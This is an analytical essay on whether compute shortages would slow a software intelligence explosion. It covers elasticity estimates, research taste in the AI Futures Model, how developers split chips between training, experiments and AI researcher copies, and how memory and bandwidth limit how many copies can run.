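Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute probably would not hold back such an explosion until its late stages. Davidson is responding to an argument by Epoch AI that used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At a = 0.5, that value would limit AI research to five or six times its current speed. Other estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

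Davidson's first group of objections concerns how well these numbers apply to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. A sceptic can fairly reply that, given this uncertainty, the true ceiling could be lower than the formula suggests as well as higher.

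Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days or weeks instead of decades. But new research methods also need testing, which may take compute. Davidson also mentions an extreme example, probably from Greenblatt, in which enough AI copies simulate an experiment by doing its arithmetic mentally. The example shows that substitution is possible in principle, but the copies themselves run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment.

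The history of AI research is more relevant than that of manufacturing. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither compute nor labour has become a hard limit on progress. This is good evidence against a very low σ for raw compute, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than the amount of compute.

### Better researchers and smaller experiments

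Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. That is compatible with a ceiling of 16 but exceeds the ceiling of five that σ = 0.7 implies at a = 0.5, so the researchers' guess and the manufacturing estimate cannot both be right. A sceptic could object that the CES ceiling applies to any amount of labour, however clever. Better researchers can exceed it only by learning more from each experiment.

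Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, a point that Eth and Davidson had made earlier. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to the production function double, and so does its output:

F(A × C, A × L) = A × F(C, L)

The ceiling then disappears, and an explosion requires only λ > β, for any value of σ. On this view, the sceptics wrongly hold fixed an input that would grow.

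Sceptics answer that experiments on models of a given capability lose their value as frontier models improve. Better algorithms make the largest training run more capable by the same factor as the experiments, so a fixed stock of chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

One of Davidson's two replies is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, x would have to keep growing for this to remove the limit. A constant x of 1,000 would give a laboratory a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the number would still be fixed. For example, if AI could learn what it needed from experiments at a thousandth of full size, its successors would have to be able to do so at a ten-thousandth.

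Davidson also replies that the sceptics' argument implies a slowdown that did not happen. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. Rapid growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have made up for the loss, but only if labour can partly replace near-frontier experiments. The history therefore counts against a σ near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but not against a σ of 0.8.

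Researchers still disagree about how large experiments need to be. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, described the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They concluded from the limited data that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from other small experiments about what works at much larger scales.

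### Choosing experiments and finding other routes

Davidson also asks how fast research could go with today's chips and an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. These researchers could have much better ideas, design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software. Many of these gains have no clear counterpart in a washing-machine factory. Davidson thinks it implausible that the maximum speed is below ten times today's, and has some doubts that it is below thirty times.

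These figures are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum is low. They also constrain the maximum more than they constrain σ, because the σ implied by a given maximum depends on a. A maximum of thirty implies a σ of about 0.83 if a is 0.5, but about 0.89 if a is two-thirds.

The last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, some of which need few large experiments. For instance, developers might find better ways to use an existing model or collect useful data from its work. The CES formula describes a process that stalls when either input runs short, but Davidson thinks progress may require only one route that isn't limited by compute.

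This works if the routes can substitute for one another. Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a system needs two processes and the compute they use adds up. If each uses half the total, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some routes also have low limits. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast. AI research might then speed up at first on the easy parts and stall on the parts that need large experiments.

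Overall, Davidson expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1 and, at a = 0.5, a ceiling of at least 32. Davidson considers the differences within this range small in the early stages of an explosion, while labour grows by a factor of ten to a thousand. With ten times the labour, research output rises 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, which is a minor difference. With a thousand times the labour, it rises 10-fold and 32-fold, and with a hundred thousand times, 20-fold and 316-fold. So even on Davidson's estimate, a shortage of compute could remove two-thirds of the potential speed-up by the end of the early stages.

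Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson published the note as rough work and calls these numbers very tentative.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a new takeoff model in December 2025 that gives experiments a central role. The AI Futures Model first combines the coding work of people and AI into a single quantity, L. It then combines L with experimental compute to get experiment throughput, X:

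X = [a(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−a)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

This is the CES formula with an extra penalty on each input. Doubling coding labour counts as only a 1.41-fold increase, to allow for duplicated effort, and doubling compute counts as a 1.57-fold increase. Its ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, within Davidson's range. But the modellers are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the current speed.

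Throughput measures how many experiments a laboratory gets through, but not whether they are worth running. That depends on "research taste", T, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies the two:

dA/dt = T × X × A^(1−β)

Taste is outside the CES formula, so compute does not cap its contribution to progress. With the same chips and code, doubling taste doubles progress. Davidson's argument about smarter researchers depends on a factor like this. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI taste rises with effective compute until it approaches a limit.

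Suppose that coding is fully automated and so abundant that X depends only on experimental compute, which stays fixed. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, progress follows

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+m−β)

and accelerates by itself if m exceeds β. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. It has the same form as Ord's condition for a software explosion, λ > β, except that better judgement has replaced a larger workforce as the driving force.

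With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 38% of simulations meet this condition. The median case does not meet it, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before. In the group's earlier model for AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

Even without a taste-only singularity, the simulations can reach superintelligence quickly because the new model lets the laboratory's compute grow. Takeoff is measured from the Automated Coder, AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, to AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%, with a median of about five years. In some simulations, the acceleration dies out and further progress depends on getting more chips.

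Lifland's own forecast is faster than the model's, with a 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year and a 60% chance of one in under three years. This is partly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware. The model also keeps σ fixed, although laboratories with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

Experiments also affect when takeoff begins. The AI 2027 timelines model counted only labour, and including experimental compute delayed the forecast for superhuman coding by about a year. Other changes to the model delayed it further. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

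METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the ceiling by assuming a Cobb–Douglas function, in which σ between labour and compute is exactly 1. In the model, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI handles 90% of the tasks, they can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task, and when it handles 99%, a hundred times as much. Research speeds up by this multiple raised to a fixed power, however scarce compute becomes.

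In the AI Futures Model, fast takeoffs depend on taste continuing to improve when experiments are scarce. There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, the model's estimates of how taste varies are based on people and checked against a survey of twelve respondents. Extending the same curve to nine standard deviations above the median researcher would make AI's choice of experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether choices that good exist. Second, researchers acquire much of their taste by running experiments, and their experience may go out of date as new models behave differently from old ones. If AI learns taste in the same way, a shortage of experimental compute would slow the growth of T as well as X, and multiplying them as if they were independent would overstate the speed of takeoff.

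## Moving chips between training, experiments and running copies

Experiments have to share a developer's chips with training runs, paying customers and the AI systems doing the research. Takeoff arguments often assume that a developer can move compute freely between these uses, and some count the same chips twice.

### From training a model to running it

In a common account of takeoff, a developer trains an AI that can do research and, as soon as training ends, runs millions of copies of it on the same chips. Amodei's estimate that a training cluster could run "millions" of copies follows this logic. The number of copies is

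copies = training compute / (training time × compute per copy)

The example fleet of a million chips delivers 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation, so it can do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP of training in 100 days. Each copy needs 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the fleet can instead run 25 million copies, as before.

But 200 billion parameters is small for a model trained with 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Dean pairs a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with a model of 10 trillion parameters. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as the 2022 DeepMind rule implies, the smaller run would produce a model with about 4 trillion. Each copy would then need about 20 times as much compute, and the fleet could run only 1.2 million copies. To run 25 million, the developer would have to match the larger model's abilities with a model a twentieth of its size. Dean expects some progress of this kind, with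 the most capable model shrinking from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027.

A more basic objection, raised in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, is that a developer whose training cluster is running copies has nowhere to train the next model. This matters a great deal if the copies are meant to build a better successor. The article suggests it is more reasonable to assume that about 60% of a developer's compute serves customers, 30% trains the next model and 10% runs experiments, though it calls these numbers extremely rough guesses. With 30% of the example fleet, the same training run would take 11 months instead of 100 days.

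The train-then-run argument is right that the end of a training run frees a lot of chips until the next run begins. In Dean's schedule for AI 2027, gaps of about two months separate the training runs of 2025 and early 2026. A developer that trains on 40% of the example fleet could use such a gap to run an extra 10 million small copies. But the schedule has no gaps in 2027, when the extra copies would be most useful.

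### Dean's division for 2027

Dean's forecast gives the most detailed division of a leading developer's compute between uses.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
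| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean keeps the share of compute that runs AI researchers between 5 and 10% throughout 2027, even though they do most of the research by the end of the year. Dean argues that research labour is already abundant by then, and running more of it would take chips away from experiments. Applying a 6% share reduced the example fleet from 25 million copies to 1.5 million. The developer Dean models has 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 and uses 6% of them to run about 600,000 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model, each generating 430 tokens a second.

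In late 2027, 45% of the chips are running models, but only 6% are running the AI researchers. The rest of the 45% produce synthetic data, serve customers and do monitoring. To produce synthetic data, a developer has a model write large amounts of text and keeps the best of it for training. A takeoff model that counts all inference compute as research labour would therefore overstate the AI workforce more than sevenfold.

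Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess. The shares are judgements about what a developer would do in the AI 2027 scenario, and no calculation shows that they are the best use of the chips.

### How developers divide their compute now

The public evidence covers spending rather than FLOP, and developers report it in categories that don't match Dean's. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending, using press reports of the total bill and the estimated training cost of each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Final training runs cost roughly $500 million, about 10% of the $5 billion spent on research and development compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had much smaller research budgets, of $141 million and $216 million.

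Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, which leaves a larger share for final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that explanation, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12.2%, close to the other two.

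These figures are hard to reconcile with Dean's for 2024, in which training runs take up about 60% of the compute that does not serve customers and experiments only 6%. Part of the difference arises because Dean counts attempts that never led to a released model as training runs, whereas Epoch AI counts them as research. Even so, experiments probably took up far more than 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If so, the rise to 35% by late 2027 would be much smaller than Dean's table implies, and developers would have fewer chips to move into experiments once AI took over the research.

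According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic's research share has instead risen. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the figures, some of them estimates, used to calculate this table.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
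|---|---|---|
| Total spending on compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Share spent on serving customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share spent on training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers | $1.14 | $6.84 |

The 27% is close to Dean's 28% for 2026. It is less than half of Inference Magazine's 60%, although that guess may have been more accurate for OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the research share between training, experiments and running Claude for its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no data from any developer on how much inference compute goes into research, the most important input to a model of automated research.

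### What a research copy costs in lost sales

A developer that wants to get the most out of its chips should move them between uses until the last chip is worth the same in each:

value of one more chip serving customers = value in training = value in experiments = value running AI researchers

If a chip is worth more in experiments than in serving customers, the developer gains by moving it, and each further move narrows the difference in value between the two uses. The opportunity cost of using a chip for research is therefore what it would have earned in its best other use, which can be much more than the rent if the company has customers waiting.

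Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate of the income a developer gives up by using chips to run AI researchers instead of serving customers. The company runs its compute as one shared resource, and customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84, of which about $5.50 was left after marketing and sales partners' cut. At that rate, a chip that rents for $2 an hour earns about $11 an hour. A developer that uses the chip to run 25 AI researchers gives up about $0.44 an hour per copy, compared with $0.08 in rent.

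This is an upper estimate, because additional customers may be willing to pay less than the average one. It also applies only while the developer cannot get more chips. If it could rent another chip at $2, it would use that chip to serve the extra customers, and the research copy would cost $0.08 again. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its fleet is roughly fixed for about a year, which is a long time in most takeoff models.

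The cost of research compute has also changed quickly. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose sixfold in a year, much faster than rents. A compute crunch like the one Epoch AI describes would make research copies even more expensive. AI progress therefore increases the value of using chips both for research and for serving customers, since a more capable model is a better researcher and a more profitable product.

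Anthropic nevertheless moved chips towards research as the lost sales grew. It presumably expects the last chip it adds to research to bring in more than $11 an hour eventually, by improving its models. A developer close to automating its research might value that chip far more, and would then give up the sales as long as investors or past profits could cover its bills. In Dean's forecast, the share of chips serving customers halves between 2026 and late 2027, but the fleet grows so much that 1.7 times as many chips serve them by the end.

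### Copies or experiments

Within the research budget, the developer has to choose between running AI researchers and running experiments. At one extreme, Inference Magazine argues that because experiments are the bottleneck on research output, a developer should run no copies until they have better ideas than the best human researchers.

Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.7. In Dean's late-2027 division of compute, moving the 6% for AI researchers into experiments would raise experimental compute by 17% and, at that elasticity, speed up research by about 12%. The copies are therefore worth running if they speed up research by more than that. This seems easy for a workforce of hundreds of thousands, even if none of them has better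 ideas than the human staff, since they can also write code, catch failing experiments early and analyse results. Inference Magazine's conclusion holds only if copies can contribute nothing but good ideas.

The production function from the discussion of experiments gives a more general answer. Let E be the compute for experiments and K the compute for running copies, and let each unit of K yield ν units of research labour. If copies do all the research, the best division of a fixed research budget is

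K/E = ((1−a)/a)^σ × ν^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, ν drops out and the division of chips between experiments and running copies never changes. When σ is above 1, the developer moves chips from experiments to copies as the copies become more efficient. When σ is below 1, it moves chips from copies to experiments as the copies improve, because it already has plenty of labour and experiments are scarce.

Suppose that a is 0.5, σ is 0.8 and the developer starts with an even split. If copies become a hundred times as efficient while experiments need as much compute as before, the best share for copies falls from 50% to 28%. The developer then has 57 times as much labour and 43% more experimental compute than at the start, and research goes 6.0 times as fast. With the split fixed at 50%, it would go 5.3 times as fast. Moving chips increases research speed by more as copies become more efficient. With unlimited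 efficiency, almost all the compute could go to experiments, which would raise the ceiling on research speed from 16 to 32 times the initial level.

Dean's judgements follow the same pattern. The ratio of copies to experiments falls from 6:14 in early 2027 to 6:35 at the end of the year, a drop of 60%. The formula gives the same drop for a hundredfold gain in efficiency at σ = 0.8. Dean's division is therefore consistent with labour and experiments being imperfect substitutes, though the match does not confirm either number.

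### Which models choose the division

Most takeoff models fix the division of compute between uses or leave it out. Ord's equation has a single stock of compute, C, all of which runs researchers. If only a constant share of the fleet runs researchers, the equation still holds with a smaller C, and the condition for an explosion is the same. At λ = 0.5, using 6% of the fleet instead of all of it makes the blow-up time about four times as long. If the share changed during the explosion, the pace of progress would change too, and a single stock of compute cannot represent that.

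*GATE* is one of the few models that optimise the allocation of compute. At each point in time, its planner divides effective compute between training larger models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running existing ones, which gets more done on the tasks AI can already do. The planner acts for the whole economy, whereas a developer competing with others might put far more into training to stay ahead.

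Cunningham and colleagues treat training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs. They weight the growth of each research input by its share of research spending, so they don't have to model the choice between inputs. This works if developers already divide their budgets well, because an input's share of spending then reflects how much it contributes.

Missing data on inference compute could bias the result. Suppose that compute for running AI researchers makes up 10% of research spending and grows tenfold a year, while all other research inputs grow threefold. Total research input then grows 3.4-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the return to research is about 0.9 instead of 1, and self-sustaining acceleration is a little further away than the original calibration suggests.

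### When running copies outweighs training

How much a model's division of compute matters depends on how much compute training takes compared with running. By one forum account, the default settings of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model imply that training an AI that can do every task takes about ten trillion times as much compute as running it for a human working year of 250 eight-hour days. The training compute would then be enough to run the AI for more than a thousand working years for every person alive. Any developer able to train such a system could run as many copies as it wanted on a tiny fraction of its chips. Training would use most of the compute, and competition between uses would hardly matter.

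That result depends on a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP, about 300 million times the example run. Other assumptions give very different ratios.

| Assumptions | Working years of one copy that cost as much as training |
|---|---|
| Default settings of Davidson's model | 10 trillion |
| Same running cost, but training takes 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 million |
| Example run, 200 billion parameters | 30 million |
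| Example run, 4 trillion parameters | 1.4 million |

In the last case, running 1.4 million copies for one working year uses as much compute as training the model did. A large AI workforce then takes up a large share of the developer's chips for as long as it works, so running copies competes with training and the train-then-run argument is much weaker.

Developers also have some control over the ratio of training to inference compute. They can train a model for longer so that it needs less compute per answer, or train it less and let it think for longer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this trade-off should keep the compute used for training and inference roughly equal. Suppose that ten times the training compute gives the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. A developer that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference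 could then use 10 for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. As evidence, Epoch AI points to Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one, so training and inference used similar amounts of compute.

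McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will overtake training by 2030 and use more than half of all AI compute, which could still mean a roughly even split. The projection covers AI data centres in general, many of which serve firms that train no large models, and it does not show how much of the inference would be AI systems doing research. A leading developer could use far more compute for inference than for training in 2030 and still have few copies working on its next model.

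## Memory, bandwidth and chip types

Every count of copies so far has divided a fleet's arithmetic speed by the arithmetic each copy needs. But chips also have to hold the model in memory and read it repeatedly, and on long tasks memory can limit a fleet to far fewer copies than its arithmetic speed would allow. Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can read that data. Two chips that count as the same number of H100-equivalents can differ greatly in both.

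### How a model writes a token

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, so that it does not have to work them out again. These results are the stored context, which engineers call the KV cache. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to:

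1. read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory;
2. read the stored context, because each new token depends on the text before it;
3. do the arithmetic.

In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI assumes that a step takes as long as the reading or the arithmetic, whichever is slower, since chips can do both at once. If a group of chips serves B copies together, each step gives every copy one token and takes

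step time = max[(W + B × k) / M, 2 × P × B / F]

W is the size of the weights in bytes, k is the size of one copy's stored context, M is the group's bandwidth, P is the number of parameters and F is the arithmetic speed the chips achieve. The weights and the contexts of all B copies, W + B × k, must also fit in memory.

All the copies run the same model, so the chips read the weights once per step, however many copies they serve. With fifty copies, each accounts for one-fiftieth of that reading. But each copy is working on its own task and has its own context, so every extra copy adds k bytes to each step. Serving more copies together therefore reduces the bytes read per token at first, but the saving shrinks once contexts make up most of the reading.

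### The example corrected

The earlier example had a million chips with the arithmetic speed of an H100, running a model with 200 billion parameters at 40 tokens a second. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB/s of bandwidth in total. The model's weights take up 200 GB at one byte per parameter, which leaves 440 GB for contexts. If each copy of the model stores 10 GB of context, 44 copies fit.

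Reading all 640 GB at each step then takes about 24 milliseconds, so each copy generates about 42 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only 5.5 milliseconds. The earlier estimate, based on the FLOP count, was 200 copies on the same eight chips.

The whole fleet runs 5.5 million copies instead of 25 million. Eight chips rent for $16 an hour, so each copy costs $0.36 an hour instead of $0.08.

If each context takes up 2 GB, memory is no longer the limiting factor. There is room for 220 copies, and reading the weights and 200 contexts takes 22 milliseconds, less than the 25 milliseconds needed for the arithmetic. The FLOP-based estimate of 200 copies is therefore correct in this case.

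| Stored context per copy | Copies on eight chips | Copies in the fleet | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 200 | 25 million | $0.08 |
| 5 GB | 88 | 11 million | $0.18 |
| 10 GB | 44 | 5.5 million | $0.36 |
| 20 GB | 22 | 2.75 million | $0.73 |

The error therefore depends on the workload. There is no error below about 2.2 GB per copy, and above that it grows in proportion to the context.

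How much text fits into 10 GB depends on the model. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores 8,000 tokens in 280 MB, or 35 KB per token. At that rate, 10 GB holds about 290,000 tokens, and memory becomes the limiting factor at about 63,000. Ordinary chatbot conversations are far shorter, but agents' contexts may be above or below that threshold. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which Nvidia describes on its technical blog, replays recorded coding tasks with an average context of about 27,000 tokens and a maximum of 131,000. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark with contexts of up to a million tokens and reports that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic on commercial systems. AIs doing research on one project for days would probably need long contexts too.

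The example assumes that chips reach the bandwidth on their specification sheets. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real test runs, it found that the chips achieved about 30% of that bandwidth, partly because of communication between them, and lost another 5 milliseconds per step. With those losses, eight H100s running 40 steps a second could read only about 160 GB per step, which is less than the size of the weights alone.

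Speculative decoding makes up for most of this loss. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed, so the group needs a step only every 75 milliseconds. That is enough time to read 563 GB and serve 36 copies, so 44 is still a reasonable estimate.

The corrected example uses only about 9% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Dean assumed 10% when estimating how much text OpenAI produced for customers in 2024. A modeller who has only FLOP data can therefore roughly account for memory by assuming lower utilisation, but the right value changes with context length.

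Memory limits also change which algorithmic improvements matter. If researchers halved the number of parameters without making the model worse, the smaller weights would free 100 GB. With 10 GB contexts, the number of copies on eight chips would rise from 44 to 54, or by 23%, whereas a calculation based only on FLOP would give twice as many copies. Halving the stored context instead would double the number to 88, although it need not reduce the arithmetic done on the weights. In the formula L = C × A, both improvements appear only as an increase in A.

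### Speed against number

Because copies share the reading of the weights, a developer can trade the number of copies for speed. With 10 GB contexts, eight H100s offer these choices:

| Copies served together | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Cost per copy-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | $16.00 | $35 |
| 10 | 89 | 893 | $1.60 | $5.00 |
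| 44 | 42 | 1,840 | $0.36 | $2.40 |

A single copy runs three times as fast as it would among 44, but each token costs about 14 times as much.

Benchmarks of real systems show the same pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, generated 161 tokens a second for each of five simultaneous requests. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each request got only 32 tokens a second and usually waited several seconds for the first token.

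The table also shows that the assumption of constant cost is wrong, even when the rent on a chip never changes. The first copy costs $16 an hour, the next 43 add nothing to the bill, and the 45th needs another eight chips. These steps average out for a developer with millions of copies, so $0.36 an hour is a good estimate of the cost of one more. The $16 an hour for the first eight chips matters much more to somebody who wants to run only a few copies.

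### The least memory that can host a model

The chips running a copy of a model must together have at least enough memory to hold its weights. An estimate based only on FLOP omits this minimum, so it implies that half a chip can run half as many copies as a whole one, and that any chip can run some.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs about 1,053 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, including overhead, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm. One H100 cannot run it, and eight can only if the operator stores the weights less precisely. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, one H100 at 40% utilisation could run 12 copies at 40 tokens a second each.

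The next table gives the number of chips needed to hold the weights alone, which leaves little or no memory for contexts. The last column is for the WSE-3, a Cerebras chip that takes up a whole silicon wafer.

| Model | Weights | H100 | GB300 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 8-bit | 200 GB | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 500 GB | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 11 | 3 | 19 |
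| Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model, 4-bit | 5,000 GB | 63 | 18 | 114 |

Many recent models need more memory relative to the arithmetic they do. Kimi K2.6 uses only a small share of its trillion parameters for any one token, which keeps the arithmetic low, but the memory has to hold all of them because the next token may need different ones. A model of this kind can need a whole server even if it uses very few FLOP per token.

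### Chips with the same arithmetic

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with the H100 nearly isolates the effect of memory size and bandwidth. The two chips have the same processor and therefore the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s. They count equally in a total measured in H100-equivalents, although Wing reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

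In the running example, eight H200s could serve 76 copies with 10 GB contexts at 40 tokens a second, compared with 44 on eight H100s. The H200s' extra memory allows about 70% more copies. With 2 GB contexts, the extra memory would make no difference, and both sets of chips would serve 200 copies.

Memory capacity can matter even when bandwidth does not change. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks each connect 72 chips and have the same total bandwidth, but the GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory instead of 13.4 TB, does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, and costs 1.2 times as much to run. If bandwidth or arithmetic were the only limit, the GB300's performance per dollar would be at most 1.25 times the GB200's. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis attributes the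 difference to memory capacity, which let the GB300 rack use efficient arrangements of the model that did not fit on the GB200 rack. The 2.31 figure is the best result across many settings, so the typical gain is smaller.

### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed replacing FLOP/s with the Inference Performance Index as a measure of how much AI work a chip can do. The index, which Li developed at Epoch AI, estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in storage and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, the connections between chips and whether the chip can use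 low-precision numbers.

The index ranks chips very differently from a count in FLOP/s.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, relative to H100 | Inference Performance Index, relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | about 3 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | about 25 |

The H200's threefold lead is larger than its advantage in either bandwidth or capacity. This can happen because contexts share memory with the weights of a large model. If the weights take up 500 GB, eight H100s have 140 GB left for contexts and eight H200s have 628 GB, or 4.5 times as much.

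A chip's capacity also depends on how it is connected to other chips. The B300 and GB300 have the same type of processor, but servers link B300s in groups of eight and GB300s in groups of 72. The index gives the GB300 about 1.9 times the B300's capacity per chip. With larger groups, the same number of chips stores fewer copies of the model's weights, which leaves more memory for contexts.

Suppose two developers each have a million H100-equivalents, one in the form of a million H100s and the other in the form of 400,000 GB300s. By the index, the second could run ten times as many agents on long tasks. Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up half of the world's AI arithmetic capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents, so they had 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic as other chips.

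Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. This difference would matter in a takeoff model if it lasted. Under the earlier formula for a growing fleet, an explosion that would take ten years on fixed hardware takes 3.7 years if the AI workforce's hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, and 2.8 years if it grows 4.6-fold.

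Growth in total agent capacity will probably slow. The GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity on the index, but the next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, has only 2.2 times the GB300's. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year before, so new capacity was already growing more slowly than the total.

The index is calculated from chip specifications and ignores how well software runs on each chip. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports AA-AgentPerf benchmark results of 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41, compared with eight in the index. The test required a minimum writing speed and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights take up 800 GB of the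 1,128 GB in eight H200s even at 4-bit precision. A smaller model or a slower target would probably narrow the gap. The index is therefore better than FLOP/s for comparing chips on long agent tasks, but no single conversion rate between chips works for every model and context.

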